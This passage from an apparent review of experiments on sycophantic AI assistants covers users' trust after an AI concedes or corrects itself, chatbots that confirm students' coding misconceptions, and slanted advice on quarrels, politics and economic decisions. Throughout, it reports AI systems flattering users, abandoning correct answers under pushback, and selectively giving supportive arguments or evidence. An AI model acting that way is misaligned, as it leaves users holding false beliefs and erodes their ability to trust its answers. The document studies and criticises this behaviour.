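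When participants didn't see the correct answers, they followed an assistant that had been wrong four times in a row about as often as one that had been right four times. The gap in the third experiment, between 38% and 48%, was not significant. When participants did see the correct answers, they learned quickly, though in the first experiment 61% still switched to an assistant's advice just after seeing it fail four times. Some of those switches were sensible, since the assistant's last answer was correct for half of the participants.

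On a seven-point scale of how often the advisor was wrong, people in the second experiment rated the always-right assistant 3.0 and the always-wrong one 4.0, but their decisions didn't reflect this difference. Their suspicion of the always-wrong assistant may have been too weak to act on, or may have formed only when they answered the questionnaire.

Trust also started high and fell. In the fourth experiment, GPT-5 persuaded 83% of the participants who disagreed with it on the first question, compared with 50% for human advisors. If people approach capitulation the same way, they will start by assuming that an assistant yields mainly to good objections, and they will need to be shown otherwise. Users aren't told the correct answer when an assistant capitulates, so capitulation resembles the condition in which people learned least.

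However, an assistant that reverses has visibly contradicted itself, and most of the assistants in these experiments argued one side throughout. Jones and colleagues separately analyzed the cases where the assistant backed down despite its instructions, which are the closest evidence on how users respond when an assistant gives way in an argument. Among participants who had disagreed with the AI, 71% ended up with its original answer when it held its position and 8% when it conceded.

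Those participants were mostly right to keep their own answer. The AI models conceded in 8.0% of conversations where they were defending a false answer, and in 1 of 1,467 where they were defending a true one. The fraction in the cook's formula is therefore more than 100, which makes a concession very strong evidence that the assistant had been wrong. But the researchers didn't assign concessions at random. A participant who argued well enough to make the assistant concede might have kept their answer even if it hadn't. Nearly half of the concessions came from one question, about a sourdough starter that doubles in size every day. An assistant told to win an argument also presumably concedes for different reasons than one whose training rewards agreement.

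### Apologies and corrections

Researchers have more often studied whether people still trust an AI after it admits a mistake. Sen and Lee (2026), in *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust*, had 120 people chat with a friendly bot called Drew. After small talk about hobbies and food, Drew made a false statement about health, for example that spinach is an exceptionally good source of iron. Participants later got a correction from Drew, from a second bot called Dr. Kerry, or from a webpage.

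All three corrections reduced belief in the false statement by similar amounts, 2.6 to 3.0 points on a seven-point scale. But participants rated Drew as more trustworthy when it corrected itself (5.59 out of 7) than when Dr. Kerry (4.79) or the webpage (4.76) corrected it. Ratings of Drew's expertise followed the same pattern. One participant wrote that anyone willing to correct their mistakes "will always earn more of my respect and trust". Another, who had learned of the error from Dr. Kerry, thought that Drew had been "super friendly to cover up" a wish to lie.

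Sen and Lee conclude that self-correction does not damage a chatbot's credibility, but their data don't establish this. They compared the three corrections with each other and had no group in which Drew made no mistake, so trust could have fallen in all three. Their reported statistics also correspond to 102 participants, not 120. The experiment covered one error in one session, and Drew offered the correction, with evidence, when nobody had objected.

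Other studies find that admitting a mistake helps. In *Evaluation of Failure Communication Strategies for Trust Repair in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), participants built LEGO cars with instructions from a chatbot and trusted it more when it admitted its mistakes than when it did not try to repair trust. The 162 people in *Who's Sorry Now* (2025) compared apologies for chatbot errors and generally preferred apologies that explained what had gone wrong to rote or empathic ones.

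Machines may even get more credit than people for correcting their mistakes. Sun and Cryder, in *To Err is Human, To Correct is Algorithmic*, described an algorithm and a human judge to 302 people and asked which they would rely on next. When neither had made a mistake, 28% chose the algorithm. When the algorithm had made an error and corrected it, 33% did, so the corrected error did not put people off. When the human had made and corrected the same error, 56% chose the algorithm. The scenario was hypothetical, but in a later study that paid bonuses for accurate predictions, seeing an algorithm learn from its errors also restored people's willingness to use it.

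Telling users that an AI has been updated can raise their trust in it, even when the AI is no more accurate than it would have been without the notice. In *Trust Development and Repair in AI-Assisted Decision-Making during Complementary Expertise*, Pareek, Velloso and Goncalves (2024) had 300 people judge an AI's labels for pictures of shapes or animals. The AI was right 80% of the time for the first ten pictures, 20% for the next ten, and 80% for the last ten. Before the last set, some participants read an apology, a denial, a promise to improve, or a notice that the developers had updated the model. The notice came with a six-second pause, but every group saw the same accuracy afterwards. The notice still raised trust above its starting level. The apology was the next most effective message, and the denial was the least effective.

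Participants in that study sensibly used the answers they could check to judge the ones they couldn't. Some pictures showed familiar things like a cat or a circle, and others showed obscure animals or invented shapes. When the AI had just labelled a familiar picture correctly, the odds that people accepted its label for an unfamiliar one were about 1.6 times higher. A user who sees an assistant concede something false could apply the same rule and start to doubt its other answers, but only if they recognise the error.

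In all of these experiments the AI corrected a real error (or, in Pareek and colleagues' study, claimed to). None involved an assistant dropping a correct answer because the user objected. But a mistaken user may not be able to tell the difference. The cook who believes 400 is right sees an assistant that listened, admitted an error and fixed it. If the trust research applies here too, a capitulation should earn this user's respect for the same reasons an honest correction would.

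### Reassured or suspicious?

Studies of sycophantic assistants, as opposed to contrite ones, have mixed results on whether sycophancy increases trust. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), people who discussed personal conflicts with a sycophantic model thought it was more capable and had more integrity than people who used a less sycophantic model thought theirs did, and they were 13% more likely to say they would use it again. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), participants rated their trust at 4.26 on average for the default version of an assistant and 3.73 for one designed to be objective, but neither of the versions designed to be more sycophantic scored higher than the default.

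Carro's *Flattering to Deceive* (2024) found the reverse. She gave 100 people three factual questions, such as the month in which Napoleon died. They answered, consulted either ordinary ChatGPT or a version built to agree with them, and then answered again. They had to use the chatbot for the first question but not for the other two. Of the 50 participants given ordinary ChatGPT, 47 used it and followed it on all three questions, compared with 29 of the 50 given the agreeable version.

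The agreeable version's sycophancy was easy to notice, and Carro acknowledges that it was highly exaggerated. She also excluded 70 of 170 participants, some because the chatbot had malfunctioned and given accurate answers. These exclusions could have removed the people who saw the subtlest sycophancy. People may not notice sycophancy when it is less blatant. In an experiment by Bo and colleagues (2025), most users saw no difference between a more and a less sycophantic assistant.

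The type of question probably matters as well. A quarrel with a friend has no correct answer to check against, so an assistant's agreement can seem like good judgment. When people ask a factual question, they want the assistant to know something they don't, and repeating their own guess doesn't help them. Capitulation happens on factual questions and leaves both answers on the screen to compare, so it is more likely to make users suspicious. One participant in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) saw ChatGPT answer simple questions inconsistently, trusted it less, and submitted a different answer from the one it gave.

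A reversal seems likely to reassure users who were confident of the wrong answer, and to show those who knew or half-knew the right one that the assistant will give in to someone who is wrong. The first claim relies on an analogy with honest corrections and the second on the case of a blatant flatterer, so neither is secure. An experiment could test both by asking people, right after a capitulation, how sure they are of the answer and how often they think the assistant would give in to someone who was wrong.

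Conlon and Schwardmann describe users who discount a sycophantic assistant's agreement, but others notice the sycophancy and follow the assistant anyway. Carro never told half of her participants the correct answers. In that half, 16 people with the agreeable chatbot followed it on all three questions. Afterwards, 15 of the 16 said that its answers had been neither reliable nor accurate, and 12 attributed this to its habit of agreeing with them.

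## Do users adopt the errors an assistant endorses?

Carro's participants could distrust an agreeable chatbot and still follow it, so users' opinions of an assistant don't show whether they end up with the wrong answer. A direct test would let real users object to a correct answer, randomly assign the assistant to concede or hold firm, and then ask the users what they believe.

No published experiment appears to have done this, so there is no direct estimate of the capitulation effect, either for mistaken users or for those who were only testing the assistant. *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy* (2026), a preliminary experiment, also describes research on sycophancy in real multi-turn collaboration as limited. Random assignment should be feasible. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), participants named a conspiracy theory they were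 unsure about, and the researchers then randomly assigned them to an AI that argued for or against it.

None of the closest studies tests this directly. Jones and colleagues didn't assign concessions at random, and nearly all the concessions were withdrawals of false claims, as was the correction in Sen and Lee's experiment. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, the most sycophantic assistant was instructed to back down under pushback and assume that the user knew better. But it was also instructed to agree with the user's claims from the start, so a mistaken user would seldom have received a correct answer to object to.

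*Be Friendly, Not Friends* (2025) comes closest to comparing assistants that concede with assistants that hold firm. It randomly assigned 224 people to a model that adapted to their opinion or one that kept its own view. Adapting raised trust when the model's tone was neutral and lowered it when the model also complimented the user. The conversations were about opinions, so the study could not show that anyone adopted an error.

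The remaining experiments use questions with right answers, and the assistant goes along with the user's mistake from the start. They can show what happens when an assistant supports a user's error instead of correcting it, but not what users think of an assistant that had the right answer and then abandoned it.

### Novices and a chatbot that agrees

In *Invisible Saboteurs*, Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025) had 24 undergraduates repair two machine-learning programs, one that predicted people's incomes and one that predicted wine quality. The researchers had planted four mistakes in each, such as failing to shuffle the data before splitting it into training and test sets. Every student used an agreeing chatbot for one program and a correcting chatbot for the other, and the researchers balanced the order and the pairings of chatbot and program.

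Both chatbots ran on GPT-4.1. For each reply, one model, which had the solutions, listed any misconceptions in the student's message, and another model received that list and wrote the reply. The only difference was that the agreeing chatbot was also instructed to be sycophantic. Without that instruction, the correcting chatbot mostly corrected the mistakes on the list. Having the list made it better at correcting mistakes than an ordinary assistant, which has to spot them by itself.

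An AI judge compared the chatbots' answers to 80 questions that contained a misconception and found the correcting chatbot more accurate on 68% of them and the agreeing one on 23%. On open-ended questions, the two were about equally accurate. In pilot sessions, students who only asked what was wrong with the code got similar help from both, so Bo and colleagues had students write down their theories before starting and encouraged them to share them with the chatbot. The results apply to people who tell an assistant what they think, as a mistaken user does when objecting, and would presumably be weaker for people who simply ask.

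Students had 10 to 15 minutes with each program. On average, they achieved 49% of the possible improvement with the correcting chatbot and 5% with the agreeing one, measured by how well the repaired program classified new data. The 5% was not significantly different from zero. Results varied widely (the standard deviation with the agreeing chatbot was 63 points), so some students evidently made their program worse. Because no group worked without a chatbot, we can't tell whether the agreeing chatbot held students back or just didn't help.

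The quizzes say more about beliefs. Before and after each session, students rated 12 statements about the program from −100 (sure it is false) to 100 (sure it is true). The researchers reversed the sign where necessary so that a positive rating always meant a correct belief, then calculated two scores:

confidence-weighted accuracy = average rating across the 12 statements

count-based accuracy = share of the 12 statements rated above zero

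The agreeing chatbot left students' confidence-weighted accuracy about 22 points lower than the correcting chatbot did, but the number of correct beliefs did not differ significantly (p = .62). A student who moves from 10 to 60 on a statement raises confidence-weighted accuracy but not the number of correct beliefs, because the student was already right and only became more confident.

Bo and colleagues also looked separately at beliefs that had been wrong at the start. The correcting chatbot significantly improved them, while the agreeing chatbot didn't significantly change them. Neither chatbot significantly changed beliefs that had been right. Bo and colleagues conclude that sycophancy can reinforce misconceptions, but these results fit better with sycophancy leaving misconceptions unchanged. Reinforcement should have made the students' wrong beliefs stronger, and the quiz didn't detect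 that, although with only 24 people it could easily have missed a small change.

The 22-point effect may not describe the typical student either. The statistical model has a separate term for heavy AI users, which offsets 17 of those points. If light users are the baseline, as they seem to be, the effect for heavy users is only about 4 points. Fifteen of the students used chatbots daily, so if "heavy" means daily, the 22-point estimate is based on the other nine.

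### What the 47% and the 71% count

In the paper, overreliance took up 47.4% of session time with the agreeing chatbot and 3% with the correcting one. Two researchers divided each session into episodes and labelled them. They counted an episode as overreliance if the student asked a question based on a misconception, the chatbot confirmed the misconception, and the student acted on the reply, for instance by applying the wrong fix. The percentages don't measure how many students were misled or how many of the chatbot's errors students accepted.

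Part of the gap also follows from the definition. An episode counts as overreliance only if the chatbot confirms a misconception, which the correcting chatbot rarely did. The labellers had to read the replies, so they almost certainly knew which chatbot had written them.

Two comparisons that found no difference are more informative. Students put misconceptions into their questions about equally often with both chatbots (p = .52), and they relied on the chatbot's advice in a similar share of episodes (p = .83). So students seem to have behaved similarly with both, and the outcome seems to have depended on the chatbot's replies. One student whose question contained a misconception got irrelevant code and spent several turns trying to make it run. "When I don't know, I just follow the chatbot," the student said afterwards. Another student rejected a correct diagnosis from the correcting chatbot,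 ignored its fix, and rated it unreliable on the grounds that it had been wrong.

Seventeen of the 24 students (71%) reportedly didn't notice the sycophancy. Of those 17, twelve saw no difference between the chatbots, and five described an unrelated one, such as formatting or depth of explanation. The other seven students mentioned agreeableness, reinforcement of their ideas, or a lack of alternatives. Nobody had told the students that the chatbots differed, and some who noticed that one session had gone badly blamed their own questions.

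Students gave the two chatbots similar ratings for helpfulness and reliability, but they said the correcting one offered more alternative ideas and that their program had improved more with it. They noticed some difference between the sessions but didn't attribute it to the other chatbot's agreement.

The sample was small (24 students), but each student used both chatbots, which removes differences in ability from the comparison. The gap in performance is unlikely to be chance (p = .003), though its size is much less certain. The students were all aged 20 to 23, at one university, and worked for a few minutes on a subject they were still learning. The result might differ for experts, who might ignore the agreement, or for complete beginners, who might have no theory to offer.

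### Guessing the rule behind 2-4-6

Batista and Griffiths used a simpler task, a number puzzle, with far more participants. If someone guesses that the rule is "goes up by 2" and then sees 8-10-12, the sequence fits both that guess and the true rule, three even numbers, so it doesn't show which is right. A sequence like 2-8-14 would show that "goes up by 2" is wrong.

Invented numbers can illustrate their model of a user who reasons correctly from evidence chosen to please them. Suppose 100 people each think there is a 70% chance that the rule is "even numbers going up by 2" and a 30% chance that it is "any even numbers", which is the true rule. Ten possible sequences fit the narrow rule, and 100 fit the broad rule, including those ten. People state guesses in proportion to their beliefs, so 70 state the narrow rule and 30 state the broad one.

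A sycophantic chatbot shows the 70 people who guessed the narrow rule a sequence that fits their guess. Any such sequence is ten times as likely under the narrow rule as under the broad one, so by Bayes' rule these people become 96% sure of the narrow rule. The 30 who guessed the broad rule get a random even sequence. For 27 of them, it rules out the narrow rule. For the other three, it fits both rules, so they also become 96% sure of the narrow rule, which is wrong.

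Average belief in the narrow rule after this exchange = (73 × 96% + 27 × 0%) / 100 ≈ 70%

The average hasn't changed, but 73 people are now nearly certain of something false. An unbiased chatbot would have shown everyone a random even sequence, and 90 of the 100 would have dropped the narrow rule at once. The sycophantic chatbot therefore prevents 63 people from being corrected. It also makes most people more certain, even though every sequence it shows fits the true rule.

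In the experiment, the chatbot gave two more sequences after 2-4-6. After each sequence, participants made a guess and rated how likely that guess was to be right, from 0 to 100. The confidence column below compares their last rating with their first.

| How the chatbot chose sequences | What someone who guessed "goes up by 2" might see | Found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
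| To fit the participant's guess | 8-10-12 | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| GPT-5.1's default behaviour | Whatever the model picked | 5.9% | +5.4 |
| To contradict the participant's guess | 2-8-14 | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| From a fixed list of random even sequences | Any three even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |

In a fifth group, the chatbot had instructions to validate participants enthusiastically and make them feel intelligent, but none about which sequences to show. In this group, 11.8% of participants found the rule, no worse than with the default model. The choice of examples seems to have mattered more than the flattering tone.

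The contradicting chatbot's result may have been weak because a participant who abandons "goes up by 2" after seeing 2-8-14 can easily move to "goes up by the same amount each time", which is also wrong. Showing people that they are mistaken doesn't necessarily lead them to the right answer, and a firm assistant that only repeats its disagreement could have the same problem.

Confidence alone is a poor guide to harm here. The group that found the rule most often also lost the most confidence, so a company that judged the chatbots by users' confidence would have preferred the default model. The reported averages imply that people who found the rule with the contradicting chatbot were roughly 50 points less sure of it than they had been of their first guess.

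Batista and Griffiths conclude that the default model behaved like the one instructed to confirm guesses. That is plausible, but their equivalence test was lenient. It allowed discovery rates to differ by up to 11.9 percentage points, so a chatbot with three times the default model's 5.9% discovery rate could have counted as equivalent. The interval they found did rule out differences larger than about 8 points. Dropout was also uneven, with 16.1% of the random-sequence group giving no final confidence rating, compared with 1.8% of the group whose guesses the chatbot confirmed. This can't explain the main result, because about a quarter of the random-sequence group would still have found the rule even if everyone who left had failed.

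Participants' error came mostly from their own first guess, which for most people is too narrow. The default chatbot failed to show them the sequences that would have exposed the error. It may also have made them slightly more confident, but the rise was small (5.4 points), and no group went through the three rounds without new examples, so the rise might have come simply from being asked the same question three times.

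### Keeping an error and acquiring one

Jones and colleagues designed their experiments to study trust, but one comparison in them bears on this question. Each participant's early conversations covered two questions they had confidently got right and two they had confidently got wrong. They randomly assigned each participant either an AI that was always right, which argued against the participant's wrong answers, or one that was always wrong, which defended those answers. In the first conversation, the AI had no track record that could affect the result.

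Across the first two experiments, when the AI argued for the truth, it persuaded 84% of the participants it disagreed with in that first conversation, all of whom had started out confidently wrong. When the AI in the third experiment argued for an answer the participant already held, confidence in that answer fell by an average of 8 points on the study's scale. These participants were already about 87% sure, which left little room for an increase, and the figure combines right and wrong answers. Still, the results suggest that agreement does little to strengthen a confident user's belief, while a good counterargument can change it substantially. Most of the harm from capitulating to such a user would be the lost correction.

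The 84% is probably too high for an ordinary firm reply. The AI had instructions to be as persuasive as possible and up to five minutes to make its case, and the participants had not already rejected its answer.

Distrust may not help the mistaken user much either. In Carro's experiment, the agreeable chatbot normally endorsed the participant's own first guess, and following the chatbot meant submitting that answer. A participant who distrusted the chatbot and relied on their own judgment could easily submit the same guess. Carro counted participants who ignored the chatbot as showing less trust, but if their guess was wrong, they ended up with the same wrong answer as if they had followed it. Her study measured whether people followed the chatbot, not how accurate they became, so it can't show how often this happened.

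A user who pushes back only as a test can only acquire an error, and people can pick up new errors from an AI. When the AI argued for a false answer in the same first conversations, it talked 57% of the people it disagreed with out of a correct one. In the third experiment, Jones and colleagues also showed some people a single line in which "the LLM Assistant" stated that the wrong answer was correct. On questions where participants were 95% sure of the right answer, 17% switched after that line and 42% after a conversation. A bare "you're right, I apologise" seems closer to the single line.

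People with no firm view are easier to mislead. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) ran five experiments with 3,132 people, using difficult questions that the AI got wrong by design. Participants could always decline to answer, but those with access to the AI almost never did. They were correct about a third as often as people without it, and their confidence nearly doubled. They picked up these errors from the AI, since many of them would otherwise have admitted that they didn't know. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) found that people who trusted chatbots more did better on questions the chatbot answered correctly and worse on those it got wrong.

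However, the people in these experiments saw the wrong answer first. A user who is testing the assistant has already read the right answer, perhaps with an explanation, before the assistant replaces it. They might accept the later answer, return to the earlier one, or give up on both and look it up. No experiment has yet measured how often each happens.

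## Does sycophantic advice push people further than no advice?

The larger experiments on sycophancy also test assistants that take the user's side from the start, and their results seem to contradict each other. In experiments on personal quarrels, talking to a sycophantic assistant made people more confident that they had behaved well. In an experiment on economic decisions, an assistant that argued mostly for the user's side still moved people away from that side. Much of the disagreement arises because the researchers compared their sycophantic assistants with different baselines.

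### Personal quarrels

Myra Cheng and colleagues published the final version of *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* in Science in March 2026. It covers three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. The researchers preregistered all three, recording their plans in advance.

In the first two experiments, participants imagined themselves in a dispute taken from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. Forum users had decided that the person asking was in the wrong, but GPT-4o's response had supported that person. Participants read a reply that either endorsed their behaviour or disapproved of it. They then wrote a message to the other person and rated how far they thought they were in the right and how willing they were to apologise or otherwise repair things. In the third experiment, participants recalled a real conflict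 of their own and discussed it for eight rounds with a model that gave one of these two kinds of reply.

The table shows how much higher or lower the average ratings were with the sycophantic reply, on a seven-point scale.

| Experiment | People | Feeling in the right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, warm or machine-like reply | 804 | +2.04 (62%) | −1.45 (28%) |
| Imagined dispute, reply labelled human or AI | 801 | +1.53 (43%) | −1.03 (21%) |
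| Participant's own dispute, live chat | 800 | +1.04 (25%) | −0.49 (10%) |

The live chat is the most realistic of the three and had the smallest effects. Judging by its percentages, people's average rating of how right they felt was about 4.2 with the disapproving model and 5.2 with the sycophantic one. Willingness to repair fell by less, from about 4.9 to 4.4, so some people who felt more justified were apparently still willing to make peace.

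The researchers didn't follow up to see whether anyone apologised. The closest evidence is the letters participants wrote to the other person, in which 75% apologised or admitted fault after a disapproving reply and 50% did after a sycophantic one. Participants risked nothing by writing a letter for an experiment, but they did choose their own words.

Another weakness of the live chat is that nobody knows who was at fault in the participants' real quarrels. Some people may have been right to feel more justified, and the disapproving model may have led others to accept blame they didn't deserve. The imagined disputes largely avoid this problem because forum users had already judged them.

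None of the three experiments shows what people would have thought without any advice. Both groups heard a definite opinion about their behaviour, so the one-point gap could mean that approval made people surer of themselves, that disapproval made them less sure, or both. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral condition, and say that people often took "neutral" replies as implicit approval. A neutral chatbot would therefore have been a poor substitute for a group that rated their conflict without discussing it. They also suggest that uncritical affirmation may leave users worse off than not asking for advice, which may be true but can't be tested with these experiments.

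### Political opinions

*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 3,285 people, including some who got no advice on the topic. Hedrih (2026) describes the first experiment in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*. In it, 1,083 Americans rated their support for gun control and their certainty about it before and after a short conversation. Some discussed gun control with an ordinary GPT-4o, some with a version instructed to validate their view, and some with a version instructed to question it. The no-advice group talked to a chatbot about owning dogs and cats.

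The pet conversation serves nearly the same purpose here as a no-chat control, because participants got no advice about gun control, though they still talked to a chatbot.

Iyer reports in *What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'* (2025) that the validating chatbot made attitudes 2.68 percentage points more extreme, and the questioning one made them 2.28 points less extreme. Without the pet group as a baseline, the researchers would have seen only a gap of about 5 points between the two chatbots and couldn't have known that nearly half of it came from the questioning one. Cheng's results could reflect a similar split, but her data don't show whether they do.

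Deliberately sycophantic advice pushed people slightly further than no advice and raised their certainty by 4.04 points. Ordinary GPT-4o did not significantly increase extremity, although Rathje and colleagues had predicted that it would. Those results can't rule out a small effect, but they don't support the fear that default assistants push people towards extreme politics.

The second experiment used GPT-5 and switched the topics to abortion, immigration and universal healthcare. The third used GPT-5, Claude and Gemini to test whether people responded to the validation itself or to the facts that accompanied it. Sycophantic chatbots left people with more extreme attitudes than disagreeable ones did, but only when the chatbots supplied facts. One-sided facts therefore seem to have caused most of the change in attitudes, while validation made the conversations more enjoyable.

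Ordinary assistants may resemble sycophantic ones more closely in how pleasant they are to talk to. Lee (2026), in *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다*, describes an experiment by Braden Hall and William Hart in which 438 people discussed a relationship problem with a validating chatbot, a challenging one or a popular model with its default settings. People enjoyed the validating chatbot more and were more eager to use it again. Those who used the challenging chatbot felt they had learned more, wrote longer messages and explained their thinking in more depth. The default model's results were close to the validating chatbot's on enjoyment and depth of thinking.

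Hall and Hart measured how people felt about the conversation and how much thought they put into it, so their findings don't conflict with the political experiments. Someone can enjoy a default chatbot as much as a flatterer without becoming more extreme. Everyone in Hall and Hart's study talked to a chatbot about their problem, so the experiment can't show whether the default model made people think less than they would have on their own.

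### Thirty economic decisions

Conlon and Schwardmann used a true no-chat control and asked a much wider range of questions. In the October 2026 version of their paper, 1,510 people each completed ten of 30 tasks, such as dividing money with a stranger, choosing an investment or estimating a tax bill. Real payments depended on the answers in 24 of the 30 tasks.

Participants first read about a task and said which way they were leaning. Each participant faced all three conditions (no chat, an ordinary chatbot and a more sycophantic one) on different tasks, in random order. The suggested opening message to the chatbot included the participant's leaning. The ordinary chatbot's instructions imitated products like ChatGPT, and the more sycophantic version had an extra instruction to help participants "feel confident in the way they're leaning".

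Even the ordinary chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument that supported the participant's leaning than one that didn't, and 62% of the arguments it gave were supportive. With the extra instruction, the difference grew to 59 points and the supportive share rose to 77%. These figures come from an AI judge that noted which arguments came up in each conversation, and whose ratings largely agreed with those of human assistants.

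If people followed the balance of arguments, this slant should have pushed the two sides apart. To test this, the researchers compared people who initially leaned in opposite directions and measured whether the gap between the two groups' average choices grew (divergence) or shrank (convergence) after a chat.

In one task, participants decided how much of $3 to send to a stranger. Suppose that, without a chatbot, those leaning towards generosity send $1.70 on average and those leaning the other way send $0.70. These amounts are invented, but the changes in the table are scaled to match the average results across all 30 tasks.

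| Condition | Leaning towards sending a lot | Leaning towards sending little | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No chat | $1.70 | $0.70 | $1.00 |
| Ordinary chatbot | $1.59 | $0.80 | $0.79 |
| More sycophantic chatbot | $1.69 | $0.72 | $0.97 |

The ordinary chatbot gave the generous group mostly arguments for generosity, yet that group became slightly less generous. In the real data, the gap narrowed by 0.22 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how much choices typically vary between people), or about a fifth of its original size. The more sycophantic chatbot narrowed it by only 0.03 standard deviations, which is statistically indistinguishable from no change.

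With the ordinary chatbot, the estimates pointed towards convergence in 25 of the 30 tasks, and ten of those results were at least marginally significant. Only one task, about how much people would pay for two bags of coffee, showed marginally significant divergence. The results did not differ significantly between moral and non-moral tasks, or between tasks with and without a correct answer.

The figure of 0.22 is probably too high, though. Three of the 30 tasks offered only two options, and someone who has already picked one can move only to the other, so even random confusion would look like convergence. When Conlon and Schwardmann used people's certainty instead of their choices for those three tasks, the overall estimate dropped to 0.13. The ordinary chatbot still brought people closer together, but the size of the effect depends partly on how those three tasks are measured.

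Convergence isn't always an improvement either, since a chatbot could produce it by telling everyone to invest half their money. The better evidence that the ordinary chatbot helped comes from the tasks with a correct answer, where it reduced people's errors by 0.12 standard deviations compared with no chat. For the subjective tasks, the only evidence is that participants were more confident they had made the best decision for themselves, and their confidence could rise whether or not the decision was good.

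Most of the 249 researchers who forecast these results correctly expected the chatbot to be sycophantic, but 82.3% wrongly expected it to drive choices apart. Only 10.0% predicted convergence as large as the experiment found. The survey asked about sycophancy before it asked about choices, which may have made the forecasters think more about the danger. Nearly three-quarters of those who did predict convergence expected flattery to backfire, so that more of it would bring people closer together, but the experiment found the opposite.

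### Do users see through the slant?

Conlon and Schwardmann think that people learned something useful from the chatbot and allowed for its bias. To illustrate their model with made-up numbers, suppose an assistant estimates that the best amount to invest is $60 out of $100, but shifts its advice $10 towards whatever the user seems to want. It tells an eager investor $70 and a cautious one $50. If both know about the shift, the eager investor subtracts $10, the cautious one adds $10, and both arrive at $60.

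Now suppose the assistant becomes more sycophantic and shifts its advice by $25, so the investors hear $85 and $35. If they still allow for a $10 shift, they infer $75 and $45 and remain $30 apart. A naive pair who allow for no shift would be $20 apart with the original assistant. In this model, sycophancy keeps people apart only when it exceeds what they expect, so a bias that users understand does them no harm.

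This explains why an ordinary chatbot could narrow the gap while a more sycophantic one barely did. The researchers also found that people who used AI at least weekly converged more than those who used it less (p = .02), which would be expected if experience teaches users about the slant. But frequent users also found the conversations more useful, so they may have been more willing to act on the chatbot's advice. The researchers did not ask participants how much bias they expected or how much they corrected for it.

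Other experiments give some reason to doubt that users correct for flattery. Rathje and colleagues found that people saw sycophantic chatbots as unbiased and disagreeable ones as highly biased. In one of Cheng's experiments, participants who thought a reply came from an AI trusted it less than those who thought a person wrote it, but the reply influenced both groups' judgments equally. This doesn't refute the model, because people can distrust AI in general without correcting for its agreeableness. But like Carro's experiment, it suggests that suspicion alone provides little protection.

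A simpler explanation is that the chatbot supplied information people lacked, and this outweighed the slant. Convergence was stronger in conversations where the chatbot gave more facts and, for questions with a correct answer, where it mentioned a number close to that answer. Convergence did not increase with the length of the conversation or the number of questions the chatbot asked, so extra time to think is probably not the reason. These are correlations within the experiment, since the researchers didn't randomly assign how many facts people heard.

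The amount of slant also mattered. For each task and version of the chatbot, Conlon and Schwardmann compared the share of supportive arguments in the first replies with the change in the gap between the two sides. Where that share was 10 percentage points higher, the chatbot produced about 0.07 standard deviations less convergence (p = .004). The first replies came from standard opening messages the researchers sent, so participants' later messages could not have affected them. The pattern also held when they compared replies within one version of the chatbot or within one task.

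The share of supportive arguments was also a better predictor of the effects than how much the chatbot agreed with or flattered people. That fits the political experiments, where one-sided facts shifted attitudes but validation without facts did not. Cheng and colleagues found that sycophantic replies were less likely to mention the other person's point of view. The three teams reached quite different conclusions about harm, but all have evidence that an assistant affects people partly by what it leaves out.

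Users can't recover information that an assistant never gives them, even if they understand its bias and discount its advice accordingly. Conlon and Schwardmann found that their more sycophantic chatbot stated fewer facts and gave the correct answer less often. In the extreme case, where an assistant concedes to everyone who objects, users can get useful information only from the answer it gave before the objection.

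The information also has to be correct. In the experiments by Marcoccia and colleagues described earlier, deliberately wrong AI advice made people less accurate than having no AI. Paying participants for correct answers and penalising wrong ones made them consult and follow the AI less, and their accuracy improved. The real payments in most of Conlon and Schwardmann's tasks may have encouraged similar care, whereas participants judging their own behaviour in a quarrel lost nothing by overrating it.

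### Why the experiments disagree

| Study | Sycophantic assistant | Compared with | Main outcome | Topic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | Endorsed the user's behaviour | An assistant that disapproved | Conviction and intentions | Personal quarrels |
| Rathje and colleagues | Validated the user's opinion | A chat about pets, an ordinary chatbot and a disagreeable one | Attitudes and certainty | Politics |
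| Hall and Hart, described by Lee | Validated the user's thinking | A default chatbot and a challenging one | Enjoyment and engagement | Relationship problems |
| Conlon and Schwardmann | An ordinary chatbot and a more sycophantic one | No chat | Choices, mostly with real money | Economic decisions |

The choice of comparison group best explains why these results differ. Cheng's experiments compared approval with disapproval and found that people were surer of themselves after approval. Conlon and Schwardmann's compared a slanted conversation with no conversation and found that people moved away from their first leaning after the slanted one. Both findings can be true of the same assistant. Like Cheng's, the smaller experiments by Bo's team and by Batista and Griffiths had no no-chat control.

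The assistants also differed much more in Cheng's experiments, where one disapproved and the other endorsed, than in Conlon and Schwardmann's, where the share of supportive arguments rose from 62% to 77%. We would therefore expect a larger effect in Cheng's. Her confidence intervals imply that the live chat changed people's sense of being in the right by roughly 0.6 standard deviations and their willingness to repair by about 0.25. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, switching from the ordinary chatbot to the more sycophantic one moved each side only about 0.1 standard deviations towards its original leaning.

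According to Cheng and colleagues, their sycophantic chat model endorsed users' behaviour about as often as leading commercial systems did. Their disapproving model was the unusual one. Conlon and Schwardmann sent their standard opening messages to 102 other models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, and all gave more supporting arguments than opposing ones. About three-quarters were less sycophantic than the experiment's ordinary chatbot, and none was as sycophantic as the version with the extra instruction. They found no significant trend in sycophancy among models released since 2024.

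The topic probably matters too, because assistants can help more with some questions than with others. An assistant can explain how to work out a tax bill or point out that a gamble pays less than it seems to. In a quarrel, it has only one side's account. It might help most by suggesting how the other person sees things, and sycophantic replies did that less often. People's self-image is also more at stake when the question is whether they behaved badly. Conlon and Schwardmann found that moral tasks were no different, but that may not extend to a fight with a sister, because their moral tasks involved strangers and small sums of money.

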